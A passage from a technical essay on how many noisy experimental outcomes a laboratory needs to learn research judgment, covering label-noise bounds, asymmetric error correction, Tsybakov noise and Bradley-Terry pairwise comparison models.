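A laboratory that compares pairs of ideas may not need these extra outcomes. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) gives an efficient algorithm for attributes that follow bell curves. It needs about d/ε + d/max(p, ε)² outcomes, where p is the share of the rarer label. For a 5 percent error rate, the first term is 20d. If the laboratory lists the two ideas in each pair in random order, both labels are equally common, so p is one half and the second term is only 4d. If it instead asks whether each idea helped,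 and only 5 percent do, the second term is 400d, so the rare label would account for most of the outcomes needed.

### What a noisy outcome is worth

The Angluin-Laird bound and the bound for classes without a perfect rule both contain the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². This is the inflation factor, the number of noisy outcomes needed to replace one clean outcome.

| Flip rate | Share of the gap between rules that remains | Inflation factor | Inflation in the sharper formula for a perfect rule | Most information one label can carry (bits) |
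|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 5 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 | 12 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | 50 | 0.03 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 | 200 | 0.007 |

The sharper formula gives higher inflation because noise also prevents the learner from discarding a rule after a single mistake. That inflation is always between one and two times 1/(1 − 2η)², so the simple factor is good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

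At the running example's flip rate of 25 percent, the 8,000 results of a researcher's whole career are about as informative as 2,000 clean ones. At 45 percent, they would be only as informative as 80. The loss at 25 percent is substantial, but it doesn't undermine Greenblatt's argument from the number of results a machine can learn from.

The inflation factor also depends on the kind of idea being tested. If all labels within each kind were equally unreliable, the flip rates implied by *The Free-Recipe Limit* would give inflation factors of about 2 for changes to the content of the training data, 4 for changes to its order and 11 for changes to its arrangement. A laboratory would then need more than five times as many outcomes to learn about arrangement as about content, even if the two were equally complex.

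The inflation factor rises so steeply with the flip rate that a small error in the measured rate can cause a large error in the estimated factor. In the running example, 60 repeated runs narrow the factor only to between 2.8 and 13, while 216 runs narrow it to between 3.2 and 5.7. The additional 156 runs are few compared with the thousands of outcomes whose required number depends on this estimate.

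### A check from information theory

Information theory provides an independent check on these numbers. A clean answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit. If the answer is flipped with probability η, it carries at most

1 − H(η) bits, where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η).

This maximum is the capacity of the binary symmetric channel, the standard model of a communication line that flips each digit with the same probability. For η = 0.25, H(η) is 0.81, so a label carries at most 0.19 bits.

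Gentile and Helmbold turned this idea into a general way of proving lower bounds. They divide the information the learner needs by the information each example provides. Picking one rule out of 2²⁰ takes 20 bits, or about 18 if the learner may fail 5 percent of the time. This assumes that the rules differ enough that no set of predictions is within ε of two of them. The learner then needs at least 18 clean labels, or at least 95 if each label has a 25 percent chance of being flipped.

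The sharper formula gives 1,260 for the same class, mostly because a label provides its full 0.19 bits only if the learner can only guess it. A learner that already predicts 95 percent of winners gets an average of 0.29 bits from a clean label and 0.037 from a noisy one. One clean label is therefore worth nearly eight noisy ones to this learner, compared with about five to a learner that is guessing and ten to one that is 99 percent accurate.

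Noisy outcomes therefore lose value faster than clean ones as the learner improves, which explains the additional factor of log(1/ε) in Gentile and Helmbold's bound. A clean label that contradicts the learner always reveals a mistake, but a noisy label that contradicts a very accurate learner is usually wrong itself. If the learner is 99 percent accurate and labels are flipped 25 percent of the time, 97 percent of the labels that contradict it are wrong.

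### When the flip rate is unknown

The learner needs to know η only to decide how many outcomes to collect, not to choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. A laboratory that can't repeat its old experiments can sometimes get an upper limit on η from the outcomes themselves, because a perfect rule is expected to disagree with a fraction η of the labels and every other rule with more.

In Angluin and Laird's procedure, the learner guesses a limit of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, and so on, halving the distance to one half each time. For each guess, the learner draws a new sample and finds the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with its labels. The learner accepts the guess if it exceeds this rate by more than a safety margin, which starts at 1/8 and halves each round. The samples grow each round because smaller margins require more precise estimates.

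Suppose again that there are 2²⁰ rules, a risk of 5 percent and a true flip rate of 25 percent. In Diochnos's version of the calculation, the first round takes about 580 outcomes and requires the lowest disagreement rate to be below 12.5 percent. The rate is around 25 percent, so the learner rejects the first guess. The second round takes about 2,400 outcomes and requires a rate below 31.25 percent, so the learner accepts 37.5 percent as its limit.

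This limit is safe, but it overstates how many outcomes the laboratory needs. Putting 37.5 percent into the Angluin-Laird bound gives 56,000 outcomes, while the true rate would have given 14,000. Diochnos proves that the limit's distance from one half is at least a quarter of the true rate's distance, so the overestimate can't exceed a factor of 16. The laboratory can reduce the overestimate by adding the last safety margin to the lowest rate it observed, which gives a limit of about 31 percent and a requirement of about 25,000 outcomes.

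If no rule in the class is perfect, the procedure no longer measures noise. The lowest expected disagreement rate is then η + R*(1 − 2η), where R* is the true error of the best rule. A flip rate of 10 percent with a best rule that errs on 20 percent of pairs gives a disagreement rate of 26 percent, as does a flip rate of 25 percent with a best rule that errs on 2 percent. The procedure would return the same limit in both cases, although the inflation factors are 1.6 and 4. The limit is still above the true flip rate, but the gap can be large, and Diochnos's guarantee no longer holds.

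The model that Wen and colleagues trained agreed with 77 percent of the recorded winners on new pairs. If the errors in those records are symmetric, the flip rate is at most about 23 percent, subject to sampling error. But the same agreement rate could equally come from perfect labels and a model that is wrong 23 percent of the time, or from a perfect model and labels that are wrong 23 percent of the time. Repeating some of the experiments with new seeds would help distinguish these cases, because it would change the random errors in the labels but not the model's mistakes.

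## Errors that depend on the result or on the idea

Many laboratories test each idea against a baseline and record whether it helped, rather than comparing ideas in pairs. They usually require a clear gain, to avoid adopting changes that were merely lucky. This makes them much more likely to miss a change that helps than to record a success for one that doesn't. Suppose the laboratory in the running example knows its baseline score precisely, half of all changes help, and a change counts as a success only if a single run beats the baseline by half a point. The laboratory will then record a success for about 6 percent of the changes that don't help and miss about 58 percent of those that do.

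The false-positive rate, ρ₊, is the share of useless ideas recorded as successes, and the false-negative rate, ρ₋, is the share of useful ideas recorded as failures. In the standard model of class-dependent noise, every useless idea has the same chance ρ₊ of being mislabeled, and every useful idea has the same chance ρ₋. Real labels fit this model only roughly, because a small gain is easier to miss than a large one.

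### Why plain training becomes too strict

A written proposal rarely settles whether the idea will work. Let p be the probability that an idea with a given description truly helps. The record can show a success in two ways. Either the idea helps and the laboratory notices, which has probability p(1 − ρ₋), or the idea doesn't help and gets lucky, which has probability (1 − p)ρ₊. The probability of a recorded success is therefore

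p(1 − ρ₋) + (1 − p)ρ₊ = ρ₊ + J·p, where J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

The signal factor, J, is the difference in recorded success rates between ideas that are sure to help and ideas that are sure not to. When both error rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the factor by which symmetric noise narrows the gaps between rules.

A laboratory with slightly less noise and a slightly lower bar might have a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false negative rate of 45 percent. J is then 0.5, the same as with symmetric flips of 25 percent. With symmetric flips, an idea that has an even chance of helping also has an even chance of being recorded as a success, so a learner that predicts the more common label recommends the ideas that are more likely than not to help. With rates of 5 and 45 percent, an idea that helps with probability p is recorded as a success with probability 0.05 + 0.5p, which reaches one half only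 when p reaches 0.9. An idea with a 70 percent chance of helping is recorded as a success only 40 percent of the time, so the learner will advise against it.

More data doesn't help, because the learner is already right about the labels. If ideas are spread evenly over all values of p, a perfect forecaster endorses half of them and is wrong 25 percent of the time. The learner that fits the labels endorses a tenth of them and is wrong 41 percent of the time, even with unlimited outcomes. Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, point out that the ordinary nearest-neighbour method, which copies the majority label among the most similar past examples, has this problem.

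The problem disappears if an idea's description determines whether it succeeds. An idea that is certain to succeed gets a correct label 55 percent of the time, and one that is certain to fail gets a correct label 95 percent of the time, so the majority label is right in both cases. This works only if both error rates are below 50 percent. If every useful idea had a 58 percent chance of a wrong label, the learner would endorse no ideas.

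### Correcting for the errors

The simplest remedy is to move the threshold. The learner estimates the probability of a recorded success and endorses an idea when this exceeds

(1 + ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2,

which is 0.30 in the example. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed that a learner can get the same effect by weighting its mistakes. In the example, failing to endorse a recorded success would cost 0.7 and endorsing a recorded failure would cost 0.3. The weighted cost of any rule is then a constant plus J/2 times its true error rate, so the rule with the lowest cost is also the most accurate one.

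A laboratory may also care more about one kind of mistake than the other. If missing a real gain is four times as bad as wasting a run, the laboratory should test any idea with at least a 20 percent chance of helping, which corresponds to a 15 percent chance of a recorded success. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extends the theory to cases where one mistake matters more than the other.

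The second remedy changes the penalty itself. Let ℓ(t, y) be the penalty for making prediction t when the true label is y. Natarajan and colleagues replace it with

[(1 − ρ of the other label) × ℓ(t, y) − (ρ of this label) × ℓ(t, other label)] / J,

where y is now the recorded label and "ρ of" a label means the chance that the record gets it wrong when it is the true one. In the example, endorsing an idea costs −0.9 if the record shows a success and 1.1 if it shows a failure. For an idea that truly helps, these have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so the average cost is exactly zero. For an idea that doesn't help, the average is exactly one. The learner pays on average what it would have paid with perfect labels.

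The correction makes each individual penalty more variable. The clean penalty is either 0 or 1, while the corrected one takes two values that are 1/J = 2 apart. Averaging away twice the spread takes four times as many outcomes, and in general it takes 1/J² times as many. This matches the inflation factor for symmetric noise, and Natarajan and colleagues proved an error bound with the same scaling. In their experiments on an artificial dataset, the corrected methods classified over 88 percent of examples correctly when 40 percent of the labels were corrupted.

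*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a simpler way to apply such a correction to weighted sums of attributes. For several common penalties, the labels affect training only through the average of the descriptions, each multiplied by +1 for a success or −1 for a failure, so only that average needs correcting. If 5 percent of failures are recorded as successes and 45 percent of successes as failures, each recorded success should count as +2.8 and each recorded failure as −1.2.

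The 1/J² factor also increases when the bar for success is stricter. In the running example, a bar of zero gives error rates of 25 percent in both directions and an inflation factor of 4. Raising the bar to half a point increases the factor to about 7.5. The usual one-sided 5 percent test puts the bar at 0.82 points, misses 77 percent of real gains, and increases the factor to about 22. A strict test is sensible for deciding which changes to adopt, but a laboratory that also wants to train a learner should keep the scores, or at least a second label that records whether the change beat the baseline at all.

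Even symmetric noise can cause trouble for most learners, because they minimize a smooth penalty instead of counting mistakes directly, which is too slow. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry proved in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) that the best rule under a penalty stays equally accurate despite symmetric noise if the penalty meets a certain condition, but none of the standard convex penalties meet it. For several of those, including the logarithmic penalty used to train most language models, earlier work had found cases in which noise leads to a worse rule. This is mainly a danger for simple models, because a model flexible enough to estimate the recorded success rate correctly for every description will still have its threshold in the right place.

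### When ranking is enough

Some uses of research judgment need only a ranking of ideas, not a threshold. The recorded success rate, ρ₊ + J·p, rises with p, so sorting ideas by their predicted chance of a recorded success puts them in the correct order. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, prove more generally that every cut-off that is optimal for clean data corresponds to some cut-off on the noisy data. A laboratory with room for ten experiments can therefore run the ten highest-ranked ideas without knowing either error rate.

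Training can also minimize balanced error, the average of the error rate on useful ideas and the error rate on useless ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite a proof that this is the only measure built from the two rates for which the best rule on noisy labels is always the best on clean ones. Training for it only requires giving recorded successes the same total weight as recorded failures. The resulting learner endorses every idea whose chance of helping is above average. If only 5 percent of ideas help, it will endorse ideas with a 6 percent chance, so it is useful for screening ideas but not for deciding which to adopt.

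### Finding the two rates

If the laboratory does need a threshold, it must know ρ₊ and ρ₋, which it can sometimes work out from the records. An idea that is certain to fail has a recorded success rate of ρ₊, and one that is certain to help has a rate of 1 − ρ₋. If both kinds of idea exist, the laboratory can calculate the two error rates from the lowest and highest success rates that the learner finds, which would be 5 and 55 percent in the example.

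Blanchard and colleagues give the exact conditions. The error rates must add up to less than one, since otherwise the records would look the same with "success" and "failure" swapped. The two classes must also be "mutually irreducible", meaning that the descriptions of useful ideas can't be a mixture of the descriptions of useless ideas and something else, or the reverse. Equivalently, p must come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Suppose useful and useless ideas differ on one attribute that follows a bell curve in each group. The condition holds if the curves have different centres and equal spreads, because ideas far enough to one side are almost certainly useful and those far enough to the other are almost certainly useless. It fails if the spreads differ, because nearly all the ideas at both extremes then come from the group with the wider spread.

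When the condition fails, the method returns the highest error rates compatible with the records. Suppose that even ideas with the most promising descriptions have only a 60 percent chance of helping, while those with the worst have none. The recorded success rates then run from 5 to 35 percent, and the learner estimates that the laboratory misses 65 percent of real gains, when it actually misses 45 percent. The threshold is always the midpoint of the observed range, here 20 percent, so the learner will endorse any idea with more than a 30 percent chance of helping.

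This failure seems likely in research. Some proposals, like multiplying the learning rate by a thousand, are practically certain to fail, so a laboratory can probably learn its false-positive rate from its records. Proposals that are certain to help are much rarer, so a better way to estimate the false-negative rate is to take changes that many earlier runs have shown to help, run each once more, and count how often that run alone would have been recorded as a failure. These changes should have effects of typical size, because the laboratory would seldom miss a large effect. The estimate doesn't need to be very precise. In the example, an error of ten percentage points in the false-negative rate moves the learner's threshold for endorsing an idea from a 50 percent chance of helping to 40 or 60 percent.

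Not knowing the error rates can also slow learning. The conditions above guarantee that the learner will eventually find the rates, but without further assumptions this can take arbitrarily long. Reeve and Kabán's nearest-neighbour paper shows that under certain smoothness conditions, a modified method learns from labels with unknown error rates almost as fast as from clean ones, ignoring constants and logarithms. But *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (Reeve and Kabán, 2019) proves that learning is necessarily slower when p approaches 0 and 1 only gradually, among increasingly rare descriptions. In one two-dimensional case covered by its formula, halving the remaining excess error takes about six times as many outcomes if near-certain ideas are common enough, and 16 times as many if they are much rarer. A laboratory could avoid this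 slowdown with a few dozen runs of known improvements.

### Equal signal, unequal information

The factor 1/J² treats all labels with the same J alike, but they can carry different amounts of information. Suppose a laboratory never records a false success and misses half of all real gains. J is again 0.5. A recorded success is now proof that the idea helped, whereas with symmetric flips of 25 percent no label proves anything. The most information that such a one-sided label can carry is

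log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.32 bits,

compared with 0.19 bits for a symmetric one.

| False negatives | False positives | Signal factor J | Most information per label (bits) | Information if 5% of ideas help (bits) | Inflation when a perfect rule exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 7.5 |
| 45% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
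| 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 3.4 |

The direction of the errors matters when few ideas help. If 5 percent of ideas help, missing half of the real gains leaves 0.12 bits of information per label, but recording half of the useless ideas as successes leaves only 0.05, because false successes then far outnumber real ones. A laboratory whose ideas mostly fail should therefore worry more about false positives than about missed gains.

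The last column is calculated with an extension of the sharper formula for symmetric noise. With symmetric flips of 25 percent, the learner needed 1,260 outcomes, but with one-sided errors it needs only about 580. The learner must know the error rates to benefit, because it has to choose the rule that makes the records most probable instead of the rule that disagrees with the fewest records.

### What random order does and doesn't fix

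Comparing ideas in pairs avoids the threshold problem if the laboratory lists the two ideas in random order and labels each pair by whether the first or the second idea won. Any source of error is then as likely to affect the first idea as the second, so both labels have the same error rate.

Randomizing the order doesn't hide what the ideas are, however. Suppose the laboratory often compares a new method with an established one, and programmers implement new methods less well. A new method that is truly better loses 40 percent of its comparisons, while an established method that is truly better loses only 10 percent. If each is better half the time, random order makes the error rate 25 percent for both labels. But the learner can still see which method is new. If p is now the chance that the new method is better, the new method wins with probability 0.1 + 0.5p, so the learner will become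 biased against new methods, favouring one only if p is above 0.8.

Errors that favour neither idea do much less harm. The three kinds of change to training data in *The Free-Recipe Limit* had different flip rates. But if flips in either direction are equally likely within each kind, the better idea still wins more often than it loses, and the best rule for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves this for noise that depends on the description but not on the true label. Under slightly stronger conditions, it also proves that a rule's excess error on true labels is at most a fixed multiple of its excess error on noisy ones, so a learner that agrees with the records nearly as often as possible is also nearly as accurate as possible.

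### Close pairs

The most important error of this kind comes from close pairs, whose flip rates approach one half. Learning theory has two models for flip rates that vary between examples. One of them, Massart noise, allows each example its own rate, as long as every rate is at or below a fixed limit that is less than one half. The three kinds of change to training data would satisfy this with a limit of 35 percent, the highest of their flip rates, if all pairs within a kind were equally noisy. Pairs of ideas in general don't satisfy it, because the difference between two ideas can be arbitrarily small.

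Tsybakov noise also allows rates arbitrarily close to one half, as long as they are rare. For each example, take the probability that the label comes out one particular way. The share of examples for which this probability lies within t of one half may be at most proportional to

t^(α/(1−α)),

where α is between 0 and 1. A larger α means fewer examples near one half and an easier problem. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, proved in August that the number of outcomes needed is of the order of

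ε^(α−2) × (d + log(1/δ)),

where ε is the allowed excess error and δ the risk of failure. Researchers had known for twenty years that no method could do better, but their best general method needed more outcomes by a logarithmic factor. The new algorithm closes this gap by splitting the examples into regions with similar noise levels and choosing a rule that satisfies a separate error limit in each. As α approaches 1, the number of outcomes grows as 1/ε, as it does when a perfect rule exists and noise is symmetric. As α approaches 0, it grows as 1/ε², as it does when no rule is perfect.

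In the running example, α is one half. The chance that the first idea wins a comparison depends on the true gap, and when σ = τ this chance is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The share of pairs for which it is within t of one half is then 2t, which is proportional to the first power of t, so α/(1 − α) = 1. Changing σ changes the constant but not α, because true gaps very close to zero are about as common as slightly larger ones. The same reasoning applies when the chance of winning follows a logistic curve instead of a bell curve.

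The number of outcomes needed then grows as d/ε^1.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning 20 weights with ε = 0.05 takes about 1,800 outcomes, compared with 400 for α near 1 and 8,000 for α near 0. This assumes that some rule in the class picks the truly better idea in every pair. Since proposals usually leave out something that matters, 1,800 is probably too low.

The ε in this formula measures agreement with the labels, not with the truth. In the running example, the best rule agrees with 75 percent of the labels, so the learner is guaranteed to agree with 70 percent. If the learner's mistakes are spread evenly over all pairs, it picks the truly worse idea 10 percent of the time. If they are all among the closest pairs, where a mistake hardly affects agreement with the labels, it could pick the worse idea 32 percent of the time. To guarantee 95 percent agreement with the truth even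 in that case, the learner would have to come within about an eighth of a percentage point of the best possible agreement with the labels, which takes on the order of 450,000 outcomes.

Few laboratories should want to pay for that guarantee. In the case where the learner errs on 32 percent of pairs, the true gap in every pair it gets wrong is below 0.3 points, so choosing the worse idea does little harm. A laboratory that wants better recipes should give large mistakes more weight than small ones. This also matters when it tests the learner, because a test set with many close pairs will make even a very useful learner look mediocre.

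### When plain training is enough

Zhu and colleagues give a general test for whether a learner can ignore the noise. For each example, take the distance of the noisy label probability from one half and divide it by the distance of the true probability from one half. If the two lie on opposite sides of one half, set the result to zero. They call this ratio the relative signal strength. Suppose it exceeds some value κ for all but a fraction s of examples. Plain training then has an excess error of at most about

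s + √(d/n)/κ,

where n is the number of outcomes. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. They also prove that without further assumptions, no method that sees only noisy labels can guarantee an excess error much below s/2 plus a similar second term. Elaborate methods for handling noise therefore offer little unless the laboratory knows something about its errors, such as the two rates.

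With symmetric flips of 25 percent, the ratio is 0.5 for every idea, so s is zero and plain training works. With error rates of 5 and 45 percent, the ratio is zero for every idea with a chance of helping between 50 and 90 percent, and plain training will keep rejecting these ideas however much data it gets. If they make up a fifth of all ideas, this raises its error rate by up to 16 percentage points, because rejecting an idea with a 90 percent chance of helping is wrong 90 percent of the time, while endorsing it is wrong only 10 percent of the time. Plain training also learns slowly about the best ideas. For an idea that is sure to help, the ratio is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and since the number of outcomes needed grows as 1/κ², learning to endorse such ideas could take 100 times as many outcomes as with clean labels. Moving the threshold to 0.30 restores a ratio of 0.5 for every idea and reduces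 that factor to 4.

A laboratory that compares ideas in pairs, randomizes their order and does not systematically underrate any type of idea can therefore train on its labels without correcting them. To check for this bias, it can draw a random sample of old comparisons for each type of idea, have someone else carefully reimplement both ideas in each comparison, and see whether any type wins noticeably more often than before.

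### Corrupted records

In the worst case, errors are deliberate and concentrated on a few ideas. Diochnos sets out the simple construction behind the limit of ε/(1 + ε) on malicious noise. Suppose two rules differ only on changes to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for a language model, and such changes make up 10 percent of all examples. Someone replaces one record in eleven with a false result for a tokenizer change. Genuine results for these changes then make up 10/11 × 10 percent, or 9.1 percent, of the records, and false ones make up another 9.1 percent. The records look the same whichever rule is true, so no learner can tell which one is, however many records it has.

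The attack works because it adds false examples of a rare kind. An adversary who can change only the labels of randomly chosen examples is much weaker. Diochnos shows that learning under this kind of corruption is no harder than learning under random flips at the same rate, if a perfect rule exists. For any kind of idea, the adversary can change only a fraction η of the labels, so most labels stay correct as long as η is below one half.

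A laboratory can produce the harmful pattern without an adversary. Suppose tokenizer changes often crash, and the software restarts each crashed run several times and logs every attempt as a defeat. These false records are a small share of the total but can outnumber the genuine results for tokenizer changes, and collecting more records in the same way does not reduce their share. They would barely change the overall flip rate, so the laboratory should remove repeated entries and check error rates separately for each kind of idea, including the rare ones.

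## Learning from which of two ideas won

The recorded winner is often wrong when two ideas are close in quality and rarely wrong when one is much better. A learner can account for this without knowing the error rates by giving each idea a quality score and assuming that the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores. If the lower-scored idea wins, the learner treats the result as luck when the scores are close and as evidence that the scores are wrong when they are far apart.

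### Two models of a comparison

The most common model of this kind is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry reformulated in 1952. If idea i has quality uᵢ and idea j has quality uⱼ, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

The difference uᵢ − uⱼ is the log-odds that i beats j, which is the natural logarithm of i's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. A difference of zero gives both ideas an even chance. In the running example, A's quality is 1.15 higher than B's, so A has a 76 percent chance of winning. Adding the same amount to every quality leaves these chances unchanged, so only the differences have meaning.

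To fit the model, the learner looks for the qualities that make the recorded results most probable. That probability is the likelihood, and its logarithm is a sum over all the comparisons:

ℓ(u) = Σ ln P(winner beats loser).

If idea i has won 60 of its 100 comparisons with idea j, and the records contain nothing else about either, the likelihood is highest at a difference of ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41.

Run-to-run noise implies a slightly different model. When scores follow bell curves, so does the difference between two single runs. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the resulting chance that i wins as

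Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where μᵢ is the idea's true average, σᵢ is its noise, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is Thurstone's model, from 1927. For A and B, the gap of 0.5 points divided by 0.71 gives the same 76 percent.

In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) treats the two as versions of one model that differ only in the curve relating quality difference to chance of winning. If all ideas are equally noisy, one standard deviation of noise in the measured gap corresponds to about 1.7 units of log-odds, and the two probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point. The bpcs software uses Bradley-Terry partly because the estimates are nearly identical and the computation is easier (*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package*, 2021).

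The models do differ on very lopsided pairs. When the true gap is four times the noise in the measured gap, the worse idea wins about 1 time in 32,000 under Thurstone's model and 1 in 900 under Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry is probably the safer choice, because real records contain failed runs and clerical errors that can reverse the recorded winner even when the true gap is large.

### How much one comparison reveals

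Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. For the log-odds difference between two ideas, each comparison contributes p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first idea wins. After n independent comparisons, the standard error of the estimated difference is about

1 / √(n · p(1 − p)).

The contribution is 0.25 when the two ideas are equally likely to win, 0.24 when the better idea wins 60 percent of the time, 0.07 at 92 percent and 0.01 at 99 percent. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) uses the same factor to weight each pair when there are many ideas.

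Close pairs contribute the most Fisher information, even though their labels are little better than coin tosses, because Fisher information measures how precisely the results determine the size of the gap between two ideas. When the ideas are nearly tied, a small change in the gap shifts the win rate noticeably, so the results determine the gap precisely. When one idea wins every time, its lead could be large or enormous and the results would look the same. The gap in a close pair may still be so small that its sign, and therefore which idea is better, remains in doubt.

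Suppose the true log-odds difference is 0.4, so the better idea wins 60 percent of the time. In the running example, this corresponds to a gap of 0.18 points. After 100 comparisons the standard error is 0.20 and a 95 percent interval extends 0.40 to either side of the estimate, so it just excludes zero if the better idea wins as often as expected. About half the time it will win less often than that, so a laboratory needs about 200 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of excluding zero. With a gap a quarter as large, it would take more than 1,500 comparisons, instead of 100, for the expected interval to just exclude zero. With a gap three times as large, it would take 15.

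Few laboratories would repeat a comparison 100 times to detect a difference of 0.18 points, but a learner can pool evidence from many pairs that differ in the same way. Near-ties are then its most useful records. In the running example, all values of p are equally common, so a comparison contributes 1/6 on average, two-thirds of the maximum.

### The number of ideas and the choice of pairs

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, studied how many comparisons it takes to estimate the quality of every item in a set. Their method uses a random walk that moves more often from loser to winner than the reverse, and scores each item by the share of time the walk spends there. With K ideas and randomly chosen pairs, the relative error shrinks towards zero as K increases if the number of comparisons grows somewhat faster than K ln K. No method works with many fewer random pairs, because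 some ideas would probably not appear in any of them. With 100 ideas, 230 random pairs leave out one idea on average, while 460 leave out any idea only about once in 100 attempts. In simulations, maximizing the Bradley-Terry likelihood gave practically the same error as the random walk.

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) derived bounds on how well the best possible method does in the worst case, known as minimax bounds. If the pairs are well chosen, the average squared error of an idea's estimated quality is proportional to K/n, where K is the number of ideas and n is the number of comparisons. Twice as many ideas need twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy, and halving the typical error takes four times as many. In the running example, the average Fisher information implies that the squared error of an estimated difference between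 two ideas is roughly 6K/n. With 1,000 comparisons among 100 ideas, the standard error is about 0.77, while the true differences have a standard deviation of 1.8, so the estimates are accurate enough to rank most pairs correctly but not the close ones.

Comparing random pairs achieves this rate, and so does comparing every idea with one common baseline, as many laboratories do. A chain, in which each idea is compared only with its neighbours, is much worse. Its squared error grows at least as fast as K²/n, so a chain of 100 ideas could take on the order of 100 times as many comparisons. Shah and colleagues also paid online workers to compare the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. Comparing all pairs worked best, and using a chain worked worst.

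The arrangement matters only when the learner has to judge two ideas that are far apart on the chain, because errors add up along it. If the learner will judge only the kinds of pairs already in its records, the average squared error is of order K/n for any arrangement that links all the ideas.

### Comparisons as an electrical circuit

The comparisons in a laboratory's archive are usually neither random nor arranged in a chain, so calculating the error requires a method that works for any set of pairs. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) developed one in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, treating the ideas as junctions in a circuit and joining each compared pair with a resistor. When each pair has been compared many times, the error is proportional to the square root of the effective resistance, which is the resistance of the single resistor that could replace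 the whole circuit between two junctions.

Suppose a laboratory has compared A with B ten times and B with C ten times, and each comparison is represented by a one-ohm resistor. Ten of these resistors in parallel have a resistance of 0.1 ohms. Current from A to C has to pass through both groups, so the resistance between A and C is 0.2 ohms, and the estimated difference between A and C has twice the squared error of the one between A and B. Ten direct comparisons of A and C would add a second path and lower the resistance between them to 1/(10 + 5) ≈ 0.067 ohms. They would also lower the resistance between A and B by a third, even though they don't include B.

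The resistance between two ideas equals the squared standard error of their estimated difference if each comparison has a resistance of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one idea wins. That is 4 ohms when the ideas are evenly matched and about 14 when one wins 92 percent of the time. If A, B and C are nearly tied, the standard error of the difference between A and C is 0.89 before they are compared directly and 0.52 after.

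In October, Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved an error bound that holds for very uneven sets of comparisons. If K is large and the qualities stay within a fixed range, then with high probability the estimated difference between any two ideas is off by at most a constant times

√(R ln K) + (ln K)² / λ,

where R is the effective resistance between the two ideas and λ is the spectral gap, a measure of how well connected the whole network is. Two large groups of ideas with only a few comparisons between them have a small λ. The theorem requires λ to be much larger than (ln K)², so every idea must appear in many comparisons. For 100 ideas, (ln K)² is about 21. Earlier results also required conditions that are hard to check, or that all ideas appear about equally often. Real archives would often fail the second requirement, because researchers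 test popular methods far more often than obscure ones.

When the network is well connected and no pair appears twice, R is close to 1/cᵢ + 1/cⱼ, where cᵢ is the number of comparisons that involve idea i. If one idea has 25 comparisons and another has 250, R is 0.044, and 0.040 of that comes from the first. A laboratory that wants to know how the two differ would therefore learn more from extra comparisons of the first idea than of the second.

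The second term of the bound reflects a bias that can remain when R is tiny. Han and colleagues worked out a case in which two ideas never face each other, but each faces every one of many other ideas L times. Adding opponents reduces the random error towards zero, but the estimated difference between the two ideas stays too large by about 3/(4L), because the opponents' qualities are uncertain. With L = 100 the excess is 0.0075, which is far too small to matter for research judgment.

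### Why new ideas need features

All these results concern ideas that the laboratory has already run, whereas research judgment concerns ideas that it hasn't. No comparisons link a new idea to the others, so any quality fits the records equally well, no matter how many comparisons the laboratory makes among old ideas. Scoring each idea separately also fails when the collection grows with the records. If every comparison involves two new ideas, 1,000 comparisons add 2,000 unknown qualities, and the ratio of ideas to comparisons, K/n, stays at 2.

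Saha and Rajkumar (2018), in *Ranking with Features*, avoid the problem by calculating an item's quality from its features. Describe idea i by a list of attributes xᵢ, such as the 20 attributes of the simple learner introduced earlier, and let its quality be the weighted sum w·xᵢ. Then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(xᵢ − xⱼ))).

The learner now has 20 weights to estimate, whether the laboratory has tested 100 ideas or 100,000, and it can score a new proposal as soon as someone has described it. Saha and Rajkumar show that for some kinds of feature structure, the number of different pairs that must be compared falls from the order of K ln K to the order of α ln α, where K is the number of items and α is the number whose features are not combinations of other items' features. With 10,000 ideas and α = 20, the number of pairs falls from about 92,000 to 60, ignoring constants. Their method needs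 more than 60 outcomes in total, because it must repeat each comparison enough times to estimate the win rate.

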